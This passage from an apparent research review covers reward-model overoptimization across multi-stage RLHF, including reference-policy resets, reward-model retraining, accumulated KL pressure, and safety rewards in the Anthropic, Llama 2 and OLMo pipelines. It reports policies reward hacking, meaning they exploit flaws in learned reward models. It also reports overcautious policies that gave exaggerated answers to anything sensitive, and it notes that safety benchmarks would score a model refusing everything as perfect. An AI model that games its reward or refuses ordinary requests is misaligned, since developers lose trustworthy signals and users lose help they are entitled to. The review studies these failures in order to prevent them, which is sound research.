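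These results may not apply to large language models. The experiment used small models, partly because four rounds took about 35 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each seed and configuration. It also used only one dataset, which contained general instructions. Like the single-run studies, it relied on a gold model and measured average quality, so it couldn't capture human labelling errors or a rise in rare dangerous answers. It also used almost no KL penalty, which led to much more severe overoptimization than a careful developer would allow.

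### Continuing from a policy that is still good

Continuing from the latest policy worked well in an experiment with more restrained training. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained the reward model between stages without collecting new judgements. They reweighted the old comparisons to better represent the current policy's answers. If a policy now gives one answer in a pair four times its original probability and the other half, the pair's weight is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

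Their theory explains why more data from the original policy may not be enough. When a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the approximation that works best for the original policy's answers usually isn't the best one for later answers. Even unlimited data from the original policy wouldn't fix this, because the reward model would still be fitted to that policy's answers.

Each stage continued from the last policy and moved the KL reference to it. An 8-billion-parameter gold model then compared the final policy's answers with reference answers, giving these win rates:

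| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Two or three stages beat ordinary training in all six settings, though only the first row averages several seeds. On the summarization task, ordinary PPO trained on as many samples as the three-stage version, so extra training doesn't explain the difference there.

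These policies started later stages from a much better point than Wolf and colleagues' continued runs. On the summarization task, even ordinary training left every policy well above its fine-tuned starting point (a 17.8% win rate for the smallest model). The KL penalty's weight was 0.05 instead of 0.0001, and the reward models learned from about 278,000 comparisons. Any of these differences could explain the better results. But the experiment shows that a policy can move away from its origin over several stages and keep improving, as long as the earlier stages haven't ruined it.

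These results are weaker evidence that retraining the reward model caused the improvement. In a single-seed test, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method, which also retrains the reward model, reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. About two thirds of the three-stage gain was therefore achieved without a new reward model.

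The reweighting was also very mild. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001 and applied a second adjustment that limits large weights. A raw weight of one million then becomes about 1.01. The method may still have worked as intended, because the probability of a whole answer can change by an enormous factor, but most old comparisons probably kept nearly equal weight.

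Ackermann and colleagues also varied the length of the stages. Retraining the reward model after every 100,000 samples gave a higher gold reward at a given KL than retraining after every 50,000 or 25,000. The multi-round formula predicts the opposite, that many short rounds work better. They suspect this happened because they reset PPO's second network, which estimates how much reward to expect, whenever the reward model changed, so short stages spent more of their time with poor estimates. Each new stage can therefore add a fixed period of poor estimates that the formula leaves out.

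### When retraining makes the errors worse

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining the reward model on fresh labels, which is meant to correct the errors a policy exploits, can instead reinforce them, because the policy determines which answers the next reward model learns from. Ordinary training ignores this effect because it treats the reward model as fixed during each policy update.

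They derive a correction that accounts for it. In a simplified version, where the reward model learns to predict an answer's true value directly, the correction to an answer's score is

−(score − true value) × sensitivity,

where the sensitivity measures how much retraining on that answer would change its score. If an answer has a score of 3, a true value of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5, the correction is −1. The policy then optimizes a score of 2, assuming that the correction has full weight. An underrated answer receives a bonus.

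The first test used a ten-dimensional simulation in which the true reward was a narrow peak. The reward model was a small neural network, retrained across 4,000 rounds on the 50 most recent outputs, all labelled with their correct values. The ordinary policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger one could substantially improve ordinary retraining.

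This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that larger proxies helped, and it may also help explain why pooling data helps. A small reward model that learns only from recent answers can fit them by becoming less accurate on other answers, and the policy can then move toward those other answers. Under those conditions, a retrained reward model isn't always safer than a frozen one, even with perfect labels.

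The test on a language model is less conclusive. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds by fine-tuning it on the best of eight answers. A separate model judged the results on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The corrected version won 440 comparisons against ordinary retraining and lost 256, but it chose among the eight answers using the true preferences, which ordinary retraining didn't have. A second version, also without access to the true preferences, estimated the correction from how the reward model's scores changed after retraining. It won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. Both versions won more comparisons than they lost, but these results don't show that ordinary retraining made the model worse over time. The researchers also retrained only the reward model's final layer, which limited its ability to learn from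 new data.

Wolf and colleagues considered whether repeated retraining eventually reaches a stable point, where optimizing a policy against the reward model and then retraining it on that policy's answers would produce the same reward model again. A theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a point if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. PPO generally doesn't meet this condition, so more rounds aren't guaranteed to bring the process closer to a stable point.

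### Other ways to update the reward during training

Several newer methods update the reward more often or more selectively. *Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and reward model together and reports less reward hacking. It updates the reward model using rule-based checks, which identify correct answers with high precision. These checks give the reward model outside evidence, but few safety questions have answers that a simple rule can verify.

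In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), training alternates between the policy and the reward model for two rounds, each with two policy updates and one reward-model update. The reward model learns partly from comparisons between successive versions of the policy, and its performance fell slightly when it learned only from these. This is another reason to keep older data, as Wolf and colleagues did in their most successful runs.

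A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and correct its errors separately. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), another language model periodically reads the policy's answers, looks for undesirable behaviour that earns a high score, and writes penalties for it. A judge then applies these penalties for the rest of the run. The method could respond to a new exploit before the stage ends, but only if the language model reading the answers recognizes the behaviour as undesirable.

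Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, apply a similar approach to control tasks. They start with a flawed, hand-written reward function and learn a correction to it from preferences. Each round compares the behaviour that the current reward produces with that of a trusted reference policy, then adds the new preferences to all the earlier ones. When the original reward function ranks two behaviours wrongly, the method mainly lowers the reward of the worse one instead of raising the reward of the better one. On tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, it matched or outperformed methods that learned a reward from scratch, and it needed far fewer preferences. Comparing every new policy with the same trusted policy could also help in language-model training, because a slow decline over many rounds is easier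 to miss when each policy is compared only with its predecessor.

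## Experiments that keep the reward model and move the reference policy

Developers who keep one reward model throughout training can still change the reference policy used in the KL penalty. In theory, training k stages to convergence with KL weight β, and resetting the reference to the current policy after each stage, is equivalent to training one stage to convergence with weight β/k. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether this holds in real training. Their experiment is the closest available test of a pipeline that reuses a frozen reward model.

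### Reference resets on a summarization task

At each reference reset, the current policy becomes the new reference and training continues from the same weights. Ackermann and colleagues reset the reference every 200 gradient steps.

The task was to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers fine-tuned each policy on example summaries and sampled 278,496 pairs of new summaries from it. An 8-billion-parameter gold model chose the better summary in each pair, and a proxy reward model learned from these choices and then stayed frozen. To optimize the policy, they used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their spread, so the reward scale stayed constant during training. The gold model then compared the final summaries with reference summaries, giving these win rates:

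| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO, reference resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |

With GRPO, resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points in three settings and made almost no difference in the fourth. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. With DPO, which has no separate reward model, resets changed the win rate by less than 2 points in either direction. Each setting has only one reported win rate, with no range across seeds, so the small differences mean little.

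They tuned the penalty weight separately for each method. For the Pythia models, they tried weights of 0.03 to 0.10 with a fixed reference and 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. Each stage of a reset run therefore applied much less pressure than a run with a fixed reference, and a reset run needed several stages to reach the same total.

For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets gave more gold reward at a given KL from the initial policy than any constant penalty weight they tried with a fixed reference. KL from the initial policy therefore didn't determine gold reward in this experiment. Two policies can be equally far from the initial policy and differ in quality because they have moved towards different answers.

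In runs of 1,500 steps, longer stages gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL, so the advantage of resets doesn't come from making the stages as short as possible. Ackermann and colleagues chose 200 steps per stage because longer stages, such as 400 steps, required too much compute.

### A control with the same theoretical optimum

At the same penalty weight, resets let a policy move further than a fixed reference would, so a weaker penalty might explain the whole gain. To check this, Ackermann and colleagues kept the first policy as the reference and divided the penalty weight β by the stage number. Starting from β = 0.3, for example, the second stage would use 0.15, the third 0.1 and the fourth 0.075. In theory, each stage then has the same optimum as the same stage of a run with resets. This schedule clearly improved on a constant penalty but did worse than the resets.

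The two methods should match in more than their optimum. If stage i − 1 has converged, the objective of stage i after a reset equals

i × [expected reward − (β/i) × KL(policy ‖ first policy)] + a constant,

which is the scheduled objective multiplied by i. The factor i should have little effect because the optimizer, Adam, largely cancels changes in the gradient's scale. The difference in gold reward must therefore come from something the ideal calculation leaves out.

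One possible explanation is that the policy doesn't fully converge. A reset makes everything the policy has learned part of the new reference, including changes that the formula for the optimum doesn't predict, while the schedule keeps pulling the policy towards where it began. Ackermann and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, suggesting that the reset penalty keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous stage.

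Another possible explanation is how the software computes the penalty. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the usual GRPO penalty weights each sampled token's update by β(π_ref/π − 1), where π_ref and π are the token's probabilities under the reference and the current policy. On average, this update reduces KL(reference ‖ policy), whereas the formula penalizes KL(policy ‖ reference). Ackermann and colleagues added the standard estimate from the TRL software library to the training loss, which normally produces this mismatch.

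The difference matters because the β/k equivalence doesn't hold for the other direction of KL. Take two equally likely one-token answers with rewards of 1 and 0. With the usual GRPO penalty, five converged stages at β = 0.3 with resets reduce the worse answer's probability to 0.04%, but one stage at β = 0.06 leaves it at 2.9%. With the penalty in the formula, both would reduce it to less than one in ten million. So the schedule may have applied less pressure than the resets did. This wouldn't by itself explain why resets did better than a range of constant weights at equal KL, but it makes the schedule a less exact control than the theory suggests.

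### Flat regions of the reward

Ackermann and colleagues think resets help because the policy ends up where the proxy reward is flatter. At a narrow peak in the proxy reward, slightly rewording an answer lowers its score a lot. If nearly identical answers have similar true quality, these score differences are too large, so the reward model is inaccurate around the peak. This kind of error is less common in broad, flat regions.

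They prove a lower limit on the resulting inaccuracy. Call two answers close if they lie within some chosen distance of each other, and suppose the true rewards of close answers differ by at most D. Let P be the probability that two answers drawn from the policy are close but have proxy scores more than K apart, where K is larger than D. The reward model's loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

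2 × (σ(K) − σ(D))² × P,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). With K = 3, D = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. For comparison, a reward model that guesses has a total loss of 0.693.

The argument also relies on the tendency of gradient descent to drift towards flat regions late in training, after the reward has levelled off. A stage that continues past this point ends with a policy in a flatter region, and the reset makes that policy the reference for the next stage.

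To test this, the researchers tracked a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy through several resets. They measured the gradient norm, which is how steeply the training objective changes with the model's weights. They also perturbed the weights in 32 random ways, recorded the largest fall in proxy reward, and used the gold model to check the proxy's accuracy on the policy's current answers. After each reset, the gradient norm rose sharply and the proxy reward climbed. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm fell, the policy became less sensitive to perturbations, and the reward model's loss decreased.

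These measurements fit the explanation but don't establish that flatness caused the improvement, since all three quantities could fall just because a stage is settling down. Penalizing the gradient norm directly is a stronger test, and Ackermann and colleagues tried this without a KL penalty. It beat resets at all three model sizes on a set of general instructions. On the summarization task, however, its best win rate in their tests with Pythia 1B was 58.4%, compared with 78.1% for resets and 62.2% for an ordinary KL penalty. The 58.4% comes from one seed, and that run may have been shorter. But if flatness were the whole reason resets worked so well on this task, a direct penalty would probably have come closer to matching them.

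Reward-model accuracy doesn't seem to fully explain the benefit of resets either. Runs with resets reached higher gold reward than runs without them even when the reward model's loss was the same.

The theory also assumes that a policy's outputs are continuous and normally distributed, which text isn't, and it covers only errors at sharp peaks. A safety judge that approves any answer opening with a warning has a broad error, because the rest of the answer can change a lot without affecting the score. Resets would offer no obvious protection against it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that favouring flat regions could even cause reward hacking if the reward model has flat but incorrect maxima, though they didn't observe this.

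### Mixed results on general instructions

The same researchers tried resets on AlpacaFarm, the instruction dataset that Wolf and colleagues used. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the comparisons and judged the final answers. The proxy reward models learned from at most 86,016 comparisons, less than a third as many as for summarization.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
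| Fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty, reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets scored half a point higher than the fixed reference at the smallest size, half a point lower at the middle size, and 3.6 points lower at the largest. The large gains on summarization therefore don't carry over to every task.

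At the middle model size, resets beat the fixed reference only in the run with the most accurate reward model. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline at this size with three seeds, which produced reward models of different accuracy. With the most accurate one, resets won 42.4% of comparisons and the fixed reference won 38.5%. In the other two runs, resets won 22.3% and 27.1%, while the fixed reference won 25.1% and 27.6%. The averages across all three runs are almost equal, at 30.6% for resets and 30.4% for the fixed reference. These results fit the idea that a moving reference lets the policy follow the reward model further, which would help when the reward model is accurate and hurt when it is not, but three runs are too few to establish this.

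These runs are also a weak test of training over many stages. They lasted 500 or 1,000 steps, long enough for only two or four resets before the end at the usual interval. The researchers stopped each run early based on its win rate during training, so they could have missed damage from later stages.

### Whether endpoint KL determines gold reward

Gao and colleagues found that changing the KL penalty only moved a policy along a single curve of gold reward against endpoint KL. But in Ackermann and colleagues' summarization runs, moving the reference policy changed the curve.

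These findings may be compatible, because Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty but didn't reset the reference. All runs with a fixed reference could share one curve while runs with resets follow another. The β/i schedule is harder to reconcile with their result, because it changes only the penalty's strength and still beat a constant penalty. The results would be consistent if the constant-penalty run just ended at a worse point on the same curve.

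The choice of algorithm could also explain the difference. Gao and colleagues used PPO, whose built-in limit on each update seemed to curb overoptimization. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of answers, so such a limit had no role. But PPO alone can't account for the difference, because moving the reference also helped PPO with an unchanged reward model in the single-seed test by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama.

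Training time may matter more. Ackermann and colleagues deliberately continued each stage after the proxy reward had levelled off, and they believe that much of the benefit comes during this extra training. The most direct test would be to add resets to Gao and colleagues' original PPO setup.

The most informative comparison for the dispute over stages is still between a fixed reference at β = 0.06 and resets at β = 0.3. Five gentle stages at β = 0.3 nominally apply the same total pressure as one strong stage at β = 0.06, but they gave more gold reward. Spreading the pressure over gentler stages can therefore help even when the reward model is frozen. This counts against a strict running-total hypothesis, in which total pressure or endpoint distance alone determines the damage.

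Gold reward could still decline after more stages. A run of 1,500 steps has only seven or eight stages of 200 steps, all on the same narrow task and with a reward model trained on plenty of data. The weaker results on general instructions give some reason to expect that the number of safe stages depends on the reward model.

### Resets in long reasoning runs

Periodic resets predate this work. In 2023, Noukhovitch and colleagues introduced Elastic Reset, which keeps a running average of the policy's weights. It periodically replaces the policy with this average and restarts the average from the initial model. They reported higher reward with less drift over the same number of steps. Elastic Reset affects distance in nearly the opposite way to a reference reset, because it pulls the policy back towards its starting point instead of letting it move further away.

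Reference resets in their current form come from ProRL, a 2025 recipe for training reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. According to the survey, such training stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL from a fixed reference grows until the penalty outweighs the reward. Resetting the reference removes the accumulated penalty and lets the policy keep learning.

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team at NVIDIA, describe a similar recipe. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight consecutive runs on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with a penalty weight of only 0.0001. They reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. They then reset the reference and started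 the second run with the same settings, and validation scores rose again.

This is the cleanest comparison in their report, but each reset also cleared the optimizer's stored state, which could have restored stable training on its own. Most later runs also changed something else, such as the training data, the reward, the number of sampled answers or the maximum length. The third run ended when the model began repeating its answers and failing to stop. The researchers then added a penalty to the reward for answers that didn't end properly, because a new reference alone wouldn't have trained the model to avoid them.

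Ackermann and colleagues question whether resets help only by relieving the growing penalty, because a weaker or declining penalty didn't work as well on summarization. The reasoning runs can't settle this question. Programs checked most of the answers, and such rewards contain far fewer errors for a policy to exploit than a learned reward model does. The eight runs show that a policy can keep improving after repeated resets, but they provide little evidence about how long a flawed safety judge would remain reliable.

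Resetting the reference also doesn't reliably rescue a run once overoptimization has begun. *ARMOR* (2026) resumed training from the best policy of a run that later deteriorated, using that policy as the new reference and testing a range of penalty weights. The paper concluded that a penalty on KL(policy ‖ reference) wasn't enough to make training both stable and productive.

They attribute the problem to the direction of the KL penalty. It heavily penalizes a policy for giving answers that the reference rarely gives, but only slightly for no longer giving good answers. If the reference gives two answers equally often and the policy drops one entirely, KL(policy ‖ reference) is only 0.69 nats, while KL(reference ‖ policy) is infinite. A policy could therefore lose some variety in every stage with little penalty, and each reset would make the narrower policy the new reference.

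### Keeping a fixed anchor as well

Even where resets improve the answers, a moving reference doesn't limit how far the policy can eventually drift. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for image generators in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*. A fixed reference becomes less useful as the model moves away from it, so several methods let the reference follow the model. If it follows too closely, the model can drift step by step and exploit flaws in the reward. They keep a moving reference but add a second KL penalty towards the original pretrained model, and they vary the penalty's strength with the reward so that it restrains exploitation late in training. They report less reward hacking, which they checked on preference measures not used in training. Because the method changes several things at once, this result doesn't isolate the effect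 of the second penalty.

An alternative for language models is to have the reference follow an average of recent policies. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) cites a method that does this with an exponential moving average of the policy's weights. The reference then changes gradually instead of being reset to the latest policy, but nothing keeps it permanently close to the first one.

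The effect of a permanent tie is easy to calculate for a frozen reward model. Suppose each stage has a penalty of weight β₁ towards the previous stage's policy and another of weight β₂ towards the first policy, both in the form KL(policy ‖ reference). If every stage reaches its optimum, the total pressure after stage k is

T_k = (β₁ × T_(k−1) + 1)/(β₁ + β₂), starting from T₀ = 0.

This total approaches 1/β₂ but never exceeds it. With β₁ = 0.3 and β₂ = 0.06, the limit is 16.7, and the total is 2.8 after one stage and 14.0 after ten. Without the second penalty, the total reaches 33.3 after ten stages and keeps growing. A developer could keep the gentle stages that worked well on summarization and still cap the total pressure on a safety reward model. The cap is only useful if the developer knows how much pressure that model can withstand.

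## Safety rewards in real multi-stage training

In theory, pressure accumulates when developers reuse one frozen safety reward model across stages and keep updating the reference policy. The best-documented pipelines worked differently. Anthropic and Meta retrained their reward models between rounds in 2022 and 2023. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which publishes its training code and data, has more recently used automatic correctness checks as the reward in reinforcement learning and put safety examples in an earlier stage.

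### Anthropic's retrained reward models

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used one reward model to score both helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added these comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models on the mixture. They then trained a new policy instead of continuing from the last one. The updates were weekly, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper. Wolf and colleagues found that the same two choices, pooling the data and restarting the policy, worked best in their synthetic experiments.

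The KL penalty towards the initial policy had a weight of 0.001. The KL usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. If anything limited overoptimization, it was more likely the retraining, the restarts and the length of each run.

One controlled test supports the retraining. The researchers trained one policy with a reward model based on about 44,000 comparisons from their early models. They trained a second policy with a reward model for which they had replaced two thirds of those comparisons with newer ones, half from best-of-n sampling and half from policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is better evidence for fresh data than a test with a gold model, because people judged the result. But the test covered only helpfulness, and it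 compared two datasets, not different numbers of rounds.

Training for harmlessness went less well. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the policy's scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. On ordinary requests, its scores were well within the range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness while under-optimizing helpfulness. Both problems occurred in the same policy, at the same distance from its starting point.

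The labelling contributed to this. For harmlessness, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two answers, so the reward model learned what to avoid but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Retraining on more labels of the same kind would probably have repeated the flaw. The researchers partly solved the problem by increasing the share of helpfulness prompts in training.

### The five versions of Llama 2

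*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and retrained both as new batches of human comparisons arrived each week. Meta eventually had about 1.4 million comparisons and trained five successive versions of the chat model.

Up to the fourth version, the developers only fine-tuned on best-of-n answers from the latest model, chosen with the best reward model available at the time. They later added PPO with a KL penalty for moving away from the original policy, weighted at 0.01 or 0.005 depending on model size.

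Each new version started again from the base model but trained on answers from the previous version, so its behaviour wasn't fully reset. Each round of selection could build on the last, as in repeated best-of-n, except that the reward model changed between rounds. The effects of each stage can therefore accumulate through the training data even when the weights are reset.

Some effects of earlier stages also disappeared. The third version, trained only on answers from the second, was worse at writing rhyming poems. The developers then added the best answers from all earlier versions. They report a considerable improvement but give no figures.

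During PPO, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score on prompts tagged as risky, and on any other prompt where the safety score fell below 0.15. On Meta's test data, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe, but they included only 55% of all unsafe answers. An unsafe answer that scored above the threshold on an untagged prompt would earn its full helpfulness score. The developers also rescaled the combined reward to a standard spread, so the same KL weight may apply different pressure in different runs.

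To check for overoptimization, Meta compared its reward models' scores with those of a more general reward model trained on open datasets. It saw no divergence and suggested that repeatedly updating the reward model may have helped. This is plausible, but Meta had no five-round run with a frozen reward model for comparison. The check could also have missed errors the models shared, because Meta's reward models learned partly from open datasets too. With GPT-4 as the judge, which the developers considered more neutral, the latest version beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, a smaller lead than it had under Meta's reward models.

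### Open pipelines since 2025

*Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) notes that developers often reset the reference policy at the start of each round. AI2's OLMo 2 is an example without a safety reward. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes three successive reinforcement-learning runs for the 13-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The first mixed mathematics with checkable instructions, such as a required format. The second used only school mathematics, and the third used harder mathematics problems. In this recipe, a rule-based checker replaces the learned reward model, and safety examples are part of the supervised fine-tuning data (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retrained the pipeline with AI2's code and measured each reinforcement-learning stage's KL penalty from a frozen copy of that stage's starting model.

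| | Anthropic, 2022 | Llama 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned safety reward in repeated rounds | Yes, combined with helpfulness | Yes, a separate model | No, only checks of correctness |
| Reward between rounds | Retrained | Retrained | Fixed rules, new problems |
| Starting point of each round | New policy | Base model | Previous stage's model |
| KL reference | Initial policy | Original policy, when using PPO | Each stage's starting model |

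OLMo 2's reference model changes between stages, which lets optimization pressure build up, but the pipeline has no learned safety reward. Anthropic and Meta used a safety reward repeatedly but kept updating it. So none of the three pipelines tests the case where the running-total hypothesis is strongest.

A later stage can still change safety without rewarding it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reasoning model, Think, which AI2 trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested Think and the ordinary chat model, Instruct, at each stage. It used two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and gives these shares of unsafe answers for the 7-billion-parameter models:

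| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning brought most of the improvement. DPO then raised the share of unsafe answers in both models, and reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. The later stages may have weakened the refusals learned in fine-tuning or favoured compliance, which could explain without overoptimization why safety in the Instruct figures peaked early and then declined. The benchmarks also count only unsafe answers, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Some of the rise in unsafe answers could come from a model that refuses less often overall, including on requests it should answer.

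### When capability training does most of the moving

In pipelines like these, most of a model's distance from its starting point probably has little to do with safety. Some stages move the model without using any reward. *Olmo 3* notes that GLM-4.5, another open model, learned to handle long documents only after supervised fine-tuning. That long-document stage used 100 billion tokens, and Kimi K2's equivalent stage used 400 billion. KL measured across such a stage includes everything the model learned from those documents.

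#### Distance can overstate the pressure on the safety reward

Suppose answers to a request vary in two independent ways. They may or may not show their working step by step, and they may or may not include a warning. Mathematics training raises the share with worked steps from 1% to 90%, at a cost of

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99) ≈ 3.82 nats.

The safety reward raises the share of answers with warnings from 50% to 60%, which adds 0.02 nats of KL. Because the two features are independent, their KLs sum to 3.84 nats, so d ≈ 1.96. The safety reward alone would have produced d ≈ 0.14. A developer who placed this policy on a curve measured for the safety reward alone would think that reward had moved the policy 14 times as far as it had, and might stop a harmless stage. Measuring KL only on dangerous prompts wouldn't solve this, because worked steps can spread to those answers too.

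#### Distance can also make the safety reward unreliable

Suppose the safety reward model was trained on answers from before the mathematics training, only 1% of which showed worked steps. It misjudges 5% of short answers but 40% of answers with worked steps, perhaps because a dangerous detail is easier to miss in a long derivation. Before the mathematics training, its overall error rate is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 40% ≈ 5%. Afterwards, when 90% of answers show worked steps, it is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.5%.

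The policy has not exploited the safety reward, and the share of answers with warnings hasn't changed. But the next safety stage will begin with a reward model that is wrong on more than a third of answers. If that stage resets the reference, its KL reading starts at zero, just when the reward model is least reliable. Total pressure on the safety reward is also zero, so the developer couldn't detect the problem from either measure.

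Bai and colleagues saw a milder version of this mismatch. Almost all their comparisons came from models with 52 billion parameters, so the answers of much smaller policies were often unlike anything in the reward model's data. Training these policies was less stable, although even some that were more than fifty times smaller improved. They also applied preference training to models first fine-tuned on Python code, and the larger ones then solved slightly more programming problems. That improvement doesn't show whether the reward model correctly judged harmful answers from those models.

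These examples call for different responses. If the safety reward contributed little of the movement, the developer may be able to keep training. If the movement has made the reward model unreliable, the developer needs new safety judgements on the current model's answers, however little the reward has been used. The developer can't distinguish these two situations from total KL.

### Safety scores during pretraining

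When the safety signal starts with pretraining, distance from the initial policy is almost meaningless, because that policy is a network with random weights and nearly all the distance comes from learning the language. The random network gives roughly equal probability to each of about 50,000 tokens. If pretraining leaves an average uncertainty of 3 nats per token, the KL divergence from the initial policy is ln 50,000 − 3 ≈ 7.8 nats per token, or 780 nats for a text of 100 tokens. Reducing the share of offensive texts from 1.4% to 0.1% can take as little as 0.01 nats per text.

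A more meaningful reference for measuring distance would be a second model trained on the same data without the safety signal. The safety signal has already shaped the model by the end of pretraining, so distance measured from that point would start at zero and omit the earlier effect.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained such pairs. Their models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. They scored the training text for offensive language, personal information or badly formatted code, depending on the task. They did measure KL, but from GPT-3, as a rough test of general ability.

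The developers used the scores in several ways. Filtering dropped low-scoring documents. Conditional training kept all the text but put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, and they later had the model continue from the "good" marker. Reward-weighted regression multiplied each passage's influence on training by exp(R/β), where R is its score.

The same factor gives the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but here the dataset takes the place of the reference policy. Since the dataset stays the same, ten passes over it have the same ideal solution as one, and pressure doesn't accumulate. Filtering is also limited. Keeping the best half of the documents moves the ideal model ln 2 (about 0.69) nats per document from the original data, and applying the same filter again removes nothing. Pressure could build up only if the model wrote new text and developers selected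 or reweighted it with the same scorer. Tan and colleagues' approach is closer to this, because their judge rewards text during pretraining.

Conditional training worked best overall. It cut the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and roughly preserved performance on language tests. Reward-weighted regression, the closest of these methods to maximising a reward, improved the scores only slightly and greatly reduced general ability.

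Korbak and colleagues also varied when conditional training began. For personal information, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with it in only the last half and 0.0023 with it in only the last tenth. Longer exposure to the same scorer therefore improved the score. But the researchers evaluated the models with the scorers they had used in training. An address that the detector overlooked would count as a success in both training and evaluation, so the experiment couldn't have detected overoptimization.

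#### Rewriting and labelling unsafe text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used safety scores to decide what to do with each text. Two classifiers rated each text from 0 (safest) to 5, and the higher rating was used. The researchers had a language model rewrite moderately unsafe texts with explanations of the risks. They turned the worst texts into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and then into educational texts about why the request was harmful.

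They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them ordinary safety fine-tuning and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. After these stages, harmful requests succeeded at these rates:

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only texts with the safest score | 43.8% |
| Safest texts and rewritten texts | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |

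Selecting only the texts with the best safety score produced the least safe model. Maini and colleagues think the model never learned to handle unsafe material. As in overoptimization, a better score led to a worse result, but the mechanism was different because the classifiers scored training data, and no policy was learning to produce answers that they overrated.

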